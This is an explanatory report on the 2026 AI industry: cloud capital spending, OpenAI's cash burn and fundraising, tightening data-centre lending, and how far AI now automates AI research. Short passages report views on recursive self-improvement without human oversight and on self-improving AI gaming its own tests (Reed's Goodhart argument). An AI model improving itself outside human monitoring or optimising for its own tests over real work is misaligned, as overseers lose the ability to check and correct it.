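That could change in 2027, when the industry expects these companies' capital spending to reach $1.3 trillion. Even if their businesses bring in about $920 billion in cash, 25% more than at the third quarter's pace, they would have to find $380 billion elsewhere. That is more than twice the roughly $160 billion of bonds that the big cloud companies had issued in 2026 by the autumn. The ratings agency S&P expects six companies, these four plus Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029.

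The $1.3 trillion would be about 78% more than in 2026, and Nvidia expects its sales to grow by 75%. The biggest buyers' budgets and the supply of chips are therefore on course to grow at about the same rate. But shareholders may not accept such budgets. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% in a day after it reported these results, their largest fall since it went public.

### OpenAI's changing plans

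OpenAI owns almost none of the data centres it uses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look* reports that in the first quarter of 2026 the company had no debt and spent just $46 million on buildings and equipment. Its suppliers borrow instead. The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025) quotes a senior OpenAI executive describing the strategy as making use of "other people's balance sheets". OpenAI's growth therefore depends on its suppliers' credit as well as its own.

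During 2025 OpenAI signed deals for $1.4 trillion of computing power. In February 2026 it told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, according to Fortune (2026). That looks like a cut of more than half, but the deals ran for eight years and the new plan covered about five:

$1.4 trillion / 8 = $175 billion a year

$600 billion / 5 = $120 billion a year

So the yearly cut was about 31%. But in July, OpenAI prepared a presentation that put compute and infrastructure at $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, or $171 billion a year, which is almost the original pace. Stan (2026) warns in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the February figure may not have included all the infrastructure in the July one.

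OpenAI expected revenue to pay for most of its compute. The Information reported in early 2026 that the company expected to spend $665 billion on training and running its models. That is much more than its expected cash burn, which is what it spends beyond the money its business brings in. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives the yearly cash burn forecasts from the same documents: $25 billion in 2026, $57 billion in 2027, $85 billion in 2028 and $51 billion in 2029, for a total of $218 billion. OpenAI expected to bring in $39 billion more than it spent in 2030, which reduces the five-year total to $179 billion.

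CGTN makes a similar mistake for 2025 when it relays a Reuters report that OpenAI "spent $8 billion". The $8 billion was OpenAI's cash burn for the year, and its total spending was about $34 billion.

According to 龙 (2026), in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, OpenAI told shareholders that by the end of 2025 it had committed to buying an estimated $665 billion of compute from cloud companies, over a period running to 2030. This matches the $665 billion in forecast costs, perhaps because a company that rents nearly all its compute has already signed contracts for most of the costs it forecasts. If so, OpenAI can't cut much of this spending when revenue disappoints.

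OpenAI has changed its forecasts of its own cash burn several times. In May it expected to burn about $305 billion from 2026 to 2030, and in July it expected to burn $278 billion over the same period. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported in December that the company expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than planned, and $40 billion in 2027. The total for those two years rose only slightly, from $82 billion to $85 billion, but more of it now comes in 2026.

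The forecast for 2027 also relies on revenue tripling from $35 billion to about $105 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. If revenue only doubled to $70 billion and costs stayed the same, OpenAI would burn $75 billion.

OpenAI would need new investors before then. At the end of March it had about $73 billion in cash and securities, having burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter. Burning another $41 billion by December would leave about $32 billion, which is less than it expects to burn in 2027 even if revenue triples. It may have received some new money since March. In September, it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. After weak demand it lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and by December it still hadn't closed the round. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore,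 2026) reports that investors dislike how fast the company spends and how little it discloses. OpenAI also has no rating from the main credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

Investors still had money, though. Anthropic had just completed the largest stock-market listing on record. Landymore says it raised $81 billion and Dina says more than $100 billion, but both rely on the Financial Times. By either figure, Anthropic raised at least four times as much as OpenAI was struggling to find. One reason may be Anthropic's smaller operating loss, which was $567 million in the third quarter, compared with about $13.5 billion for OpenAI.

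### Which borrowers do lenders turn away?

*The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, October 2026) described growing fear and exasperation among the lenders behind the AI boom. *With Data Centers, Lenders Are Getting a Lot More Selective* (Coen, 2026) reported that some doubted whether data centres were a distinct kind of investment, and that local opposition was making them harder to finance.

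The deals show how much more borrowers have to pay. *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* (董静, 2026), citing The Information, reports that CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner building a data centre for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 7.875% interest. Investors paid only 98.5 cents for each dollar CleanSpark must repay. If the bonds ran for five years, that discount would raise the yield to a little over 8%. CleanSpark also had to promise to repay the debt in stages. A tenant as strong as Meta used to reassure investors, but they now also worry that the building won't be finished on time.

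Developers with weak credit have sold four such data-centre bonds since July, all at a discount. Only three of the ten before that had one. 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026) reports that yields on some bonds and loans for AI infrastructure have passed 10%. Stronger companies pay much less extra:

| Borrower | Conditions in autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| The largest cloud companies | The extra yield that investors want has risen by 0.25 percentage points this year, against 0.04 for highly rated companies in general |
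| Oracle, SpaceX and Broadcom | Insurance against default costs about as much as it does for companies with poor credit ratings |
| CleanSpark | 7.875% interest, a discount and staged repayment |
| The riskiest projects | Yields above 10% |

Three banks that helped to arrange some of the largest loans for OpenAI's sites, Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG, have also become warier of lending to data centres.

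*The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports the most alarming drop: companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June and $23 billion in September. But a few huge deals can dominate a month's total, and large technology companies raised tens of billions of dollars in the last week of October alone. The people who arrange these deals told The Information that no major one had been withdrawn. Connor Minnaar, a bond investor at Manulife, said that for many companies the cost of borrowing still mattered less than getting capacity running quickly.

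Raising money cost more for nearly everyone in late 2026, but only weaker borrowers risked being unable to raise it. This still matters for the supply of compute because newcomers account for almost half of planned American capacity. Large companies can't easily take over all of those projects. Microsoft, for example, has plenty of cash but was relying on outside firms for the capacity that arrived late.

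Strong borrowers also make it harder for weak ones to borrow. A pension fund that buys Google's bonds has less left to lend to a riskier data centre. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh has said that the flood of technology bonds is one reason government borrowing costs have risen, which pushes up everyone else's.

In early December, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rents for chips, a sign that the chip shortage might be easing. Unsold servers alone could mean that buyers had nowhere to plug them in, but that should have made working chips scarcer and raised their rents. Together, the unsold servers and falling rents suggest that buyers can't or won't pay. One report isn't enough to establish how common this is, and it conflicts with Nvidia's statement in November that supply was still limiting its growth.

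### Why not order as much compute as possible?

Dario Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a data center" would probably exist within one to three years. Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying every chip it could get. Amodei answered that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how soon customers would pay for it. He said trillions of dollars of revenue could arrive one year after such AI exists, or two, or conceivably five. He compared this to polio, which the world still hasn't eradicated despite having had a vaccine for decades.

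Because companies order compute so far ahead, a small error in a revenue forecast can be dangerous. A hypothetical company with $50 billion in revenue might expect revenue to triple to $150 billion next year and sign contracts that bring its total costs to the same amount. If revenue only doubles, the company loses $50 billion that year.

$150 billion of costs − $100 billion of revenue = $50 billion missing

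The company has doubled its sales in a year and may still go bankrupt. If it had planned for revenue to double, it would have broken even. If demand had tripled under that plan, it would have turned away up to $50 billion of sales, a serious loss, but one it could have survived.

The amount the company needs also depends on how long the gap lasts. If revenue doubles again the next year, to $200 billion, the company has to cover only one year's shortfall. If growth slows to 25%, revenue is $125 billion in the second year and $156 billion in the third, so the company has to raise $75 billion in total. It has to ask for this money just after missing its forecast, when lenders are least likely to agree.

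A careful company can therefore commit to spending at most its lowest plausible revenue plus the cash it has or can count on raising. In the example, a company with no spare cash can safely commit to $100 billion, and one with $50 billion in the bank can commit to $150 billion. Each extra dollar of cash allows another dollar of orders, even if the company never spends that cash. This may be why Anthropic sold so many shares even though it already had cash.

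Patel objected that a company with a country of geniuses could put them to work on AI research or new businesses instead of waiting for customers. Amodei replied that research has diminishing returns. If a company spends $100 billion a year on compute and uses half of it for research, he said, raising that share to 70% would pay for a model only 1.4 times as large. The extra $20 billion might be better spent serving customers or hiring engineers. When Patel said a competitor might buy the extra compute, Amodei agreed that this would give the competitor some advantage but said it might go bankrupt first. His reply holds unless the AI's own work starts earning money before the bills are due, and neither of them could say how soon it would.

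Anthropic's results in 2026 illustrate the risks of ordering too little compute and of ordering too much. Amodei said its annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of the year and had been growing tenfold a year, though he wouldn't bet on that continuing. At that pace it would have reached about $42 billion by mid-August, the middle of the third quarter. Mowshowitz gives revenue for that quarter of $16.8 billion, or $67 billion annualised. Anthropic had ordered too little compute, which led it to buy expensive short-term compute that quarter. But revenue grew by 45% in the quarter, which is only 4.4-fold growth if sustained for a year. Amodei had said that a company that orders compute for tenfold growth and gets fivefold goes bankrupt.

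Even a cautious AI company has to commit to spending a lot on compute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of cloud compute, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases. It owes much of this even if its customers use little. By June, those customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, and many can leave with little or no notice. These figures overstate the gap, because most customers pay for what they use without committing to a fixed amount. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone was more than $10.8 billion. Still, Anthropic bears most of the risk that demand will fall, and it has started to offer discounts to customers who commit for several years.

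Amodei thought the industry as a whole was buying about as much as his forecast implied. He estimated that it was building 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and that this would roughly triple each year, reaching perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt a year, 300 gigawatts would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. The chip factories probably couldn't keep up, since Dylan Patel's figures for EUV machines imply at most 200 gigawatts a year by 2030. On Amodei's path, the industry would therefore reach a physical limit before the end of the decade, if investors paid for everything up to that point.

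### How a late site becomes a money problem

A developer has to pay interest from the day it borrows, but the site earns nothing until it opens. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion to build a site, about what an empty one-gigawatt building costs, and expects it to earn 12% a year, or $1.2 billion after running costs. If the site is late, the developer borrows more to pay the interest. This is its yearly profit once the site is open:

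| Interest rate | Opens on time | One year late | Two years late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | $400m | $336m | $267m |
| 11% | $100m | −$21m | −$155m |

If a developer borrows at 8%, a year's delay cuts its profit by about a sixth. At 11%, the same delay turns a profitable site into one that loses money every year. CleanSpark pays roughly 8%, and the riskiest borrowers pay roughly 11%. 董静 uses the same 12% return to explain why some projects barely make financial sense.

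A delay costs far more once the chips are in the building. Abilene's chips and buildings cost $31.2 billion, and interest on that at 8% is more than $200 million a month. The chips also lose value as newer ones come out. This is a good reason to buy servers late, as Amazon does.

Contracts determine who pays for a delay. Oracle, for example, sent a force majeure notice over the blocked gas pipeline to Project Jupiter in New Mexico. People familiar with the project's $18 billion loan told The Information that Oracle has to pay its rent even if the site never gets power. Bryant thinks Oracle can defer the rent but still owes some payments to the project's financiers. Lenders may therefore lose nothing, but one banker expected the dispute to make some banks demand stricter terms on other projects, which could raise borrowing costs for other developers.

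Delay can help a tenant that ordered too much. If the invented company's revenue only doubles and a third of its new sites are a year late, it has less compute than it wanted but also a smaller bill, as long as its contracts let it pay only for what arrives. Bryant mentions experts who think bottlenecks are good for the AI boom because they stop supply from growing faster than demand. But the developers of those late sites still owe interest, and they include many of the weaker borrowers that lenders are already avoiding.

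## Would AI that does AI research remove the need to hire people?

A company that wants more researchers has to find them, outbid their employers and wait while they learn the job. If AI models could do the work of researchers and of the people who build and check training tasks, the company could rent more chips and run more copies of a model instead. Hiring would then stop being a separate limit, because the company's supply of labour would grow with its compute.

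Labour could even grow without more chips. If a model needs half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies. If models get better at research, each copy gets more done, including in the search for the next improvement. This loop is known as recursive self-improvement. Forethought uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for a version in which better software greatly speeds up progress while the number of chips grows only slowly.

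Automating only part of the work does much less than automating all of it. If research has ten equally long steps and AI does nine of them instantly, the work goes only ten times as fast, and the company still needs people for the tenth step.

### How much AI research does AI already do?

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), this means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November the company followed this up with OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates how often agents finish the work that researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

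| Work given to agents | Finished without human help |
| --- | --- |
| Tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| Tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% in March, 35% in October |
| Watching training runs for problems | 79%, August to mid-October |
| Writing code for running models | 25%, August to mid-October |

Researchers may have learned which tasks to give to agents, so better models don't necessarily explain all of the improvement.

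OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. At the prices customers pay, the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, which is about $600,000 over a working year. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. These figures measure activity, which can grow much faster than useful results. Although nobody thinks research went 50 times as fast, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025.

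Agents make few of the research decisions. In September, very little of what they wrote was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and judged results. Researchers interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' judgement and said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. But they also said that Codex had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

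Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a different measure, an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction, under supervision. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings.

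METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on whether any of this speeds up progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. The team tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, which would be 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the pace would then have been about 1.18 times the old one, so AI would have made Anthropic roughly 1.6 times as fast.

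That number is shaky. Lorica says the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This assumes that the last parts of the job will be as easy to hand over to AI as the first, but OpenAI's success rates already differ threefold between two kinds of technical work.

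### Who checks the AI's research?

Whether delegating a task to an AI agent saves time depends on how long it takes to give instructions and check the result. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and an agent completes it 46% of the time but produces nothing useful when it fails. The agent saves an average of 83 minutes of work per task. If giving instructions and checking the result takes the researcher 20 minutes, the net saving is about an hour. If it takes an hour, the net saving is only 23 minutes.

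When AI produces many research results at once, checking them can take a lot of work. On 6 October, OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that relied on it. It also revised 14 others.

AI can learn to do some of the checking. Ryan Greenblatt suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a developer could plant a subtle bug in a training recipe and reward a model for finding it. He expects finding bugs to be one of the easier research skills to teach, because small experiments can usually show whether a bug is real.

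Companies may also keep people involved on purpose. Kaplan writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, given how uncertain they are about alignment (getting AI systems to act as intended). He was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt common limits on measures such as pre-training loss, and that each promise not to cross a limit until it is good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Under such a rule, a shortage of people who can do this work could slow a company even if AI could do all the other research.

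### Could AI learn a job from far fewer examples?

Automating AI research wouldn't by itself teach a model to be a lawyer. Forethought argues that it would get there indirectly, because AI researchers would invent a better way of learning. It distinguishes three ways in which a developer can be short of data:

- Quantity: it needs more of what it already has, such as more coding tasks of the same difficulty.
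- Quality: it needs better examples of the same skill, such as an expert's step-by-step solution to a hard problem.
- Coverage: it has nothing on a skill, such as operating a particular factory machine.

Forethought accepts that poor training coverage could significantly delay the automation of AI research itself. Models have plenty of code to learn from but few examples of good research judgement. If RL keeps generalising poorly, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of their work. So on Forethought's view, hiring could remain a limit for now.

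After that, Forethought expects AI to develop an algorithm that learns from about as few examples as a person does. Sceptics reply that an algorithm developed in a data centre won't work in a hospital or a factory. Forethought answers that learning algorithms transfer well to new settings, even though trained models don't. The AlphaZero algorithm learned both chess and Go, although a model trained to play chess can't play Go. Similarly, people can learn string theory even though human learning evolved for life on the savannah.

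If AI could learn efficiently, collecting data would be a short project. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience per job. The government list that Mercor uses has 923 occupations, so this would take 923,000 people. Paying them an assumed $10,000 each would cost $9.2 billion, a small part of the cash Anthropic holds. The developer would still have to recruit them, but they would be doing their normal jobs. Nobody would have to write tasks or scoring guides, which companies find hard to organise today.

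Forethought concedes that AI would face two difficulties. First, developers now improve their data by drawing on what people already know, either from experts or from software people have built. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to create better examples itself, by thinking for longer or inventing harder problems. Second, today's models have learned about the transformer, the design behind most of them, from millions of human-written articles, tutorials and programs that explain or use it. A method that AI had just invented would have no such material, so the AI would have to write it, and models often learn less from AI-written text than from human text.

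Forethought thinks that these obstacles would slow the explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still speeds up. This depends on the slowdown staying roughly constant. If the first advance took twice as long, the second four times and the third eight times, each would take 24 months and progress would not speed up. Forethought gives reasons to expect a one-off slowdown, but nobody has yet run research far enough beyond human knowledge to measure it.

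The larger uncertainty is whether AI researchers will find the learning algorithm at all. Human learning shows that such efficiency is possible, but not that AI researchers will reach it quickly. Forethought itself says it is unclear how much more sample-efficient language model training has become, and is unsure whether training a model from scratch will ever be as sample-efficient as a person. Its argument relies on several other possible routes: models that learn while they work, examples that AI generates from a little real data, or an entirely new approach.

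### What if the data doesn't exist?

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that better learning won't help where there is nothing to learn from. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Reed thinks that AI improving itself in an isolated data centre would improve at its own tests much more than at anything else.

Code is unusual because the internet contains the work itself, whereas for most jobs it has only descriptions and advice. There is no equivalent of GitHub for raising money for a start-up or negotiating with a militia. Reed gives the example of the board game Dominion, where Claude can write persuasive strategy advice but isn't great at playing. If the internet had never existed, Reed guesses, teaching models to code would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and most other work is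 in that position now. Everyone on Mercor's platform together works about 10 million hours a year, so even 10 billion hours would take them a thousand years.

Reed gives two reasons why simulations can't replace practice on real work. First, an AI can't tell whether it has improved at a task without access to the real thing. Even in coding, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the well-known SWE-bench test. Second, a simulator can't supply information that doesn't exist until people act, such as whether customers want a product that isn't yet on sale. Reed therefore expects AI to learn most jobs only by doing them, no faster than the real world allows.

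The second reason is strong for product launches and elections, but it doesn't apply to a lot of office work. The arithmetic in a banker's workbook can be checked, and an experienced banker can judge the rest without waiting for the market. The first reason is also weaker than it looks. Models have kept getting better at real programming despite graders that accept bad code, as OpenAI's researchers can see from the tasks they give them.

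The most doubtful step in Reed's argument is the reply to Forethought's plan. Reed says researchers can't choose between learning algorithms without a varied set of real problems to test them on. But Forethought proposes developing an algorithm on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones, such as a multiplayer game, specialist accounting software and an old government computer system. An algorithm that learned all of these quickly would probably learn a new office job quickly too. People also become good negotiators without studying millions of recorded negotiations.

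Forethought and Reed both think AI will need examples from real jobs, but they disagree about how quickly it can get them. Forethought thinks the examples can be collected in months once AI learns efficiently, and guesses that AI would then learn most work in competitive industries within a year. Reed thinks they will arrive only as fast as companies put AI to work. Some feedback is slow however efficiently AI learns. If it takes two years to find out whether a business strategy worked, a thousand companies trying it at once will get more results, but they will still have to wait two years.

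### Can customers replace paid experts?

If AI learns by doing jobs, customers could supply much of the training data that developers now buy. When a banker corrects a workbook that a model made, the correction is a worked example that the developer didn't have to commission. OpenAI's hundred former bankers could make about 5,000 workbooks a year. If customers had a model make a million workbooks a year and let the developer see their corrections to 1% of them, the developer would get 10,000 corrected workbooks.

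This creates a loop in which a better model attracts more customers, whose use provides more data to improve it. The model improves much more on common tasks than on rare ones. If the error rate on a task fell by 20% each time its number of uses doubled (an invented rate), it would be about a ninth as high on a task customers run a million times as on one they run a thousand times, because a million is about ten doublings of a thousand. A developer may want to sell its first workbooks at a loss to get the data, unless competitors can copy the improvement from the model's answers.

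The loop can't start until the model is useful enough for people to try it, so the developer still needs experts to get it that far. The loop also depends on customers noticing mistakes. If they accept workbooks with wrong figures, the developer trains its model to produce plausible workbooks, which is what Reed worries about.

The biggest obstacle is getting companies' permission to train on their data. Many companies have an advantage over their competitors because of what they know, and a model trained on that knowledge could serve those competitors too. Forethought says the winning sales pitch to businesses today is a promise never to train on their data. It expects developers to overcome this either by paying more than the business could ever earn from its secrets, or by training a separate model that only that business can use. Businesses can agree to a separate model more easily, but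 each one learns from a single firm's data, so the developer loses much of the benefit of spreading its costs across customers. Employees may also resist training their replacement. Reed concludes instead from the same facts that owners of data have more power than they realise, and that AI companies may find it easier to enter an industry themselves.

AI companies already have full access to one workplace, their own. Greenblatt describes how a model could run real experiments there, and how the developer could then see which ones worked and turn them into training tasks. No customer has to agree to this, which is one reason to expect AI research to be automated before law or banking.

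### Does compute become the limit instead?

More AI researchers would need more chips to run their experiments. If a researcher spends half the week writing code and half waiting for experiments to finish, writing code ten times as fast makes them only 1.8 times as productive, because the waiting takes as long as before.

OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. In August, security rules restricted work on the company's Astra model, and the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the RL work that OpenAI tracked fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips.

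How much extra labour helps when compute is fixed depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it in 2025, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, then

compute per researcher = constant × (pay ÷ price of compute)^*σ*

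so one can estimate the elasticity, *σ*, from how strongly companies switched to compute as it became cheaper relative to pay. For example, if the ratio of pay to compute prices rose tenfold and compute per researcher rose 380-fold, *σ* would be about 2.6. That is roughly what Whitfill and Wu found, and it means labour can replace compute quite easily.

The second version of the estimate counts experiments at the scale of the largest current models instead of raw compute. It gave an elasticity of about zero, which means labour can't replace compute at all. Each calculation has become cheaper, but these experiments need far more compute every few years, so they have become more expensive relative to researchers' pay. The number of experiments per researcher hardly responded to that change in price. The same history therefore supports opposite conclusions about whether labour can replace compute,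 depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the models.

The CES formula used earlier for compute and data shows how much this matters. With labour and compute weighted equally, and compute held fixed, 100 times as much research labour has these effects:

| Elasticity | Research output |
| --- | --- |
| 2.6 | about 35 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | twice as much |
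| 0 | no change |

The truth is probably between the two estimates. Greenblatt says that experiments near full scale have historically been important, and that deciding which to run may be the hardest part of research to automate. But companies can choose to work at a smaller scale. He notes that Anthropic's Mythos costs about $50 per million output tokens, not much more than GPT-4's roughly $30, and thinks one reason is that developers have kept models small enough to train new ones often. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefits of some algorithms grow with scale, which suggests that small experiments would miss important discoveries.

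Data on four companies over ten years can't settle this. The method also assumes that companies could buy as much of each input as they wanted at the market price, which isn't true during a chip shortage. Whitfill and Epoch AI's Anson Ho later argued that the debate needs experiments. Researchers could, for instance, give similar teams different amounts of compute and compare their progress.

For now, OpenAI's November survey offers a rough clue. The median researcher said they would give up either 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff to keep their coding agents. If the two losses would hurt equally, 1% of compute is worth about 1.4 times as much to a team as 1% of its staff. So researchers seem to consider both scarce, but the question was hypothetical, and the answers don't show what would happen if labour grew a hundredfold.

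AI labour also uses chips that could run experiments. If each researcher had 2,000 chips for experiments at $2 an hour, the chips would cost $96,000 a day, 40 times the cost of the median researcher's use of agents in October. But that use had been doubling about every month, and at that pace its cost would match that of the chips in less than six months.

### Five years of progress in one?

Greenblatt's median forecast is that fully automated AI research would produce four or five years of AI progress in one year. He expects full automation around 2030 or 2031.

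Because chip supply would grow little in that year, better algorithms and data would have to make up for the missing compute. Greenblatt estimates that five years of ordinary progress would therefore take about eight years' worth of algorithmic progress, but his own example suggests about ten. He thinks a model trained today with as much compute as GPT-3 had in 2020 would match the best models of about three years ago. If so, six years of algorithmic progress at fixed compute produced about three years' worth of ordinary progress.

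Research would then have to go eight to ten times as fast on almost the same chips. In the table above, 100 times as much labour is enough only if the elasticity is about 1 or higher. If it is 0.5, research never goes more than twice as fast, however many AI researchers the company runs. AI might speed up research further by designing experiments that need less compute, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

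Forethought is confident about data but takes the compute problem seriously. It says that some advances work better when training runs use more compute and data, and that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much software improves each time total research effort doubles. If software improved 2.8-fold per doubling, progress would accelerate. At half that rate, it would improve only 1.7-fold per doubling, and the loop would gradually slow down. Forethought concludes that the compute problem "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion.
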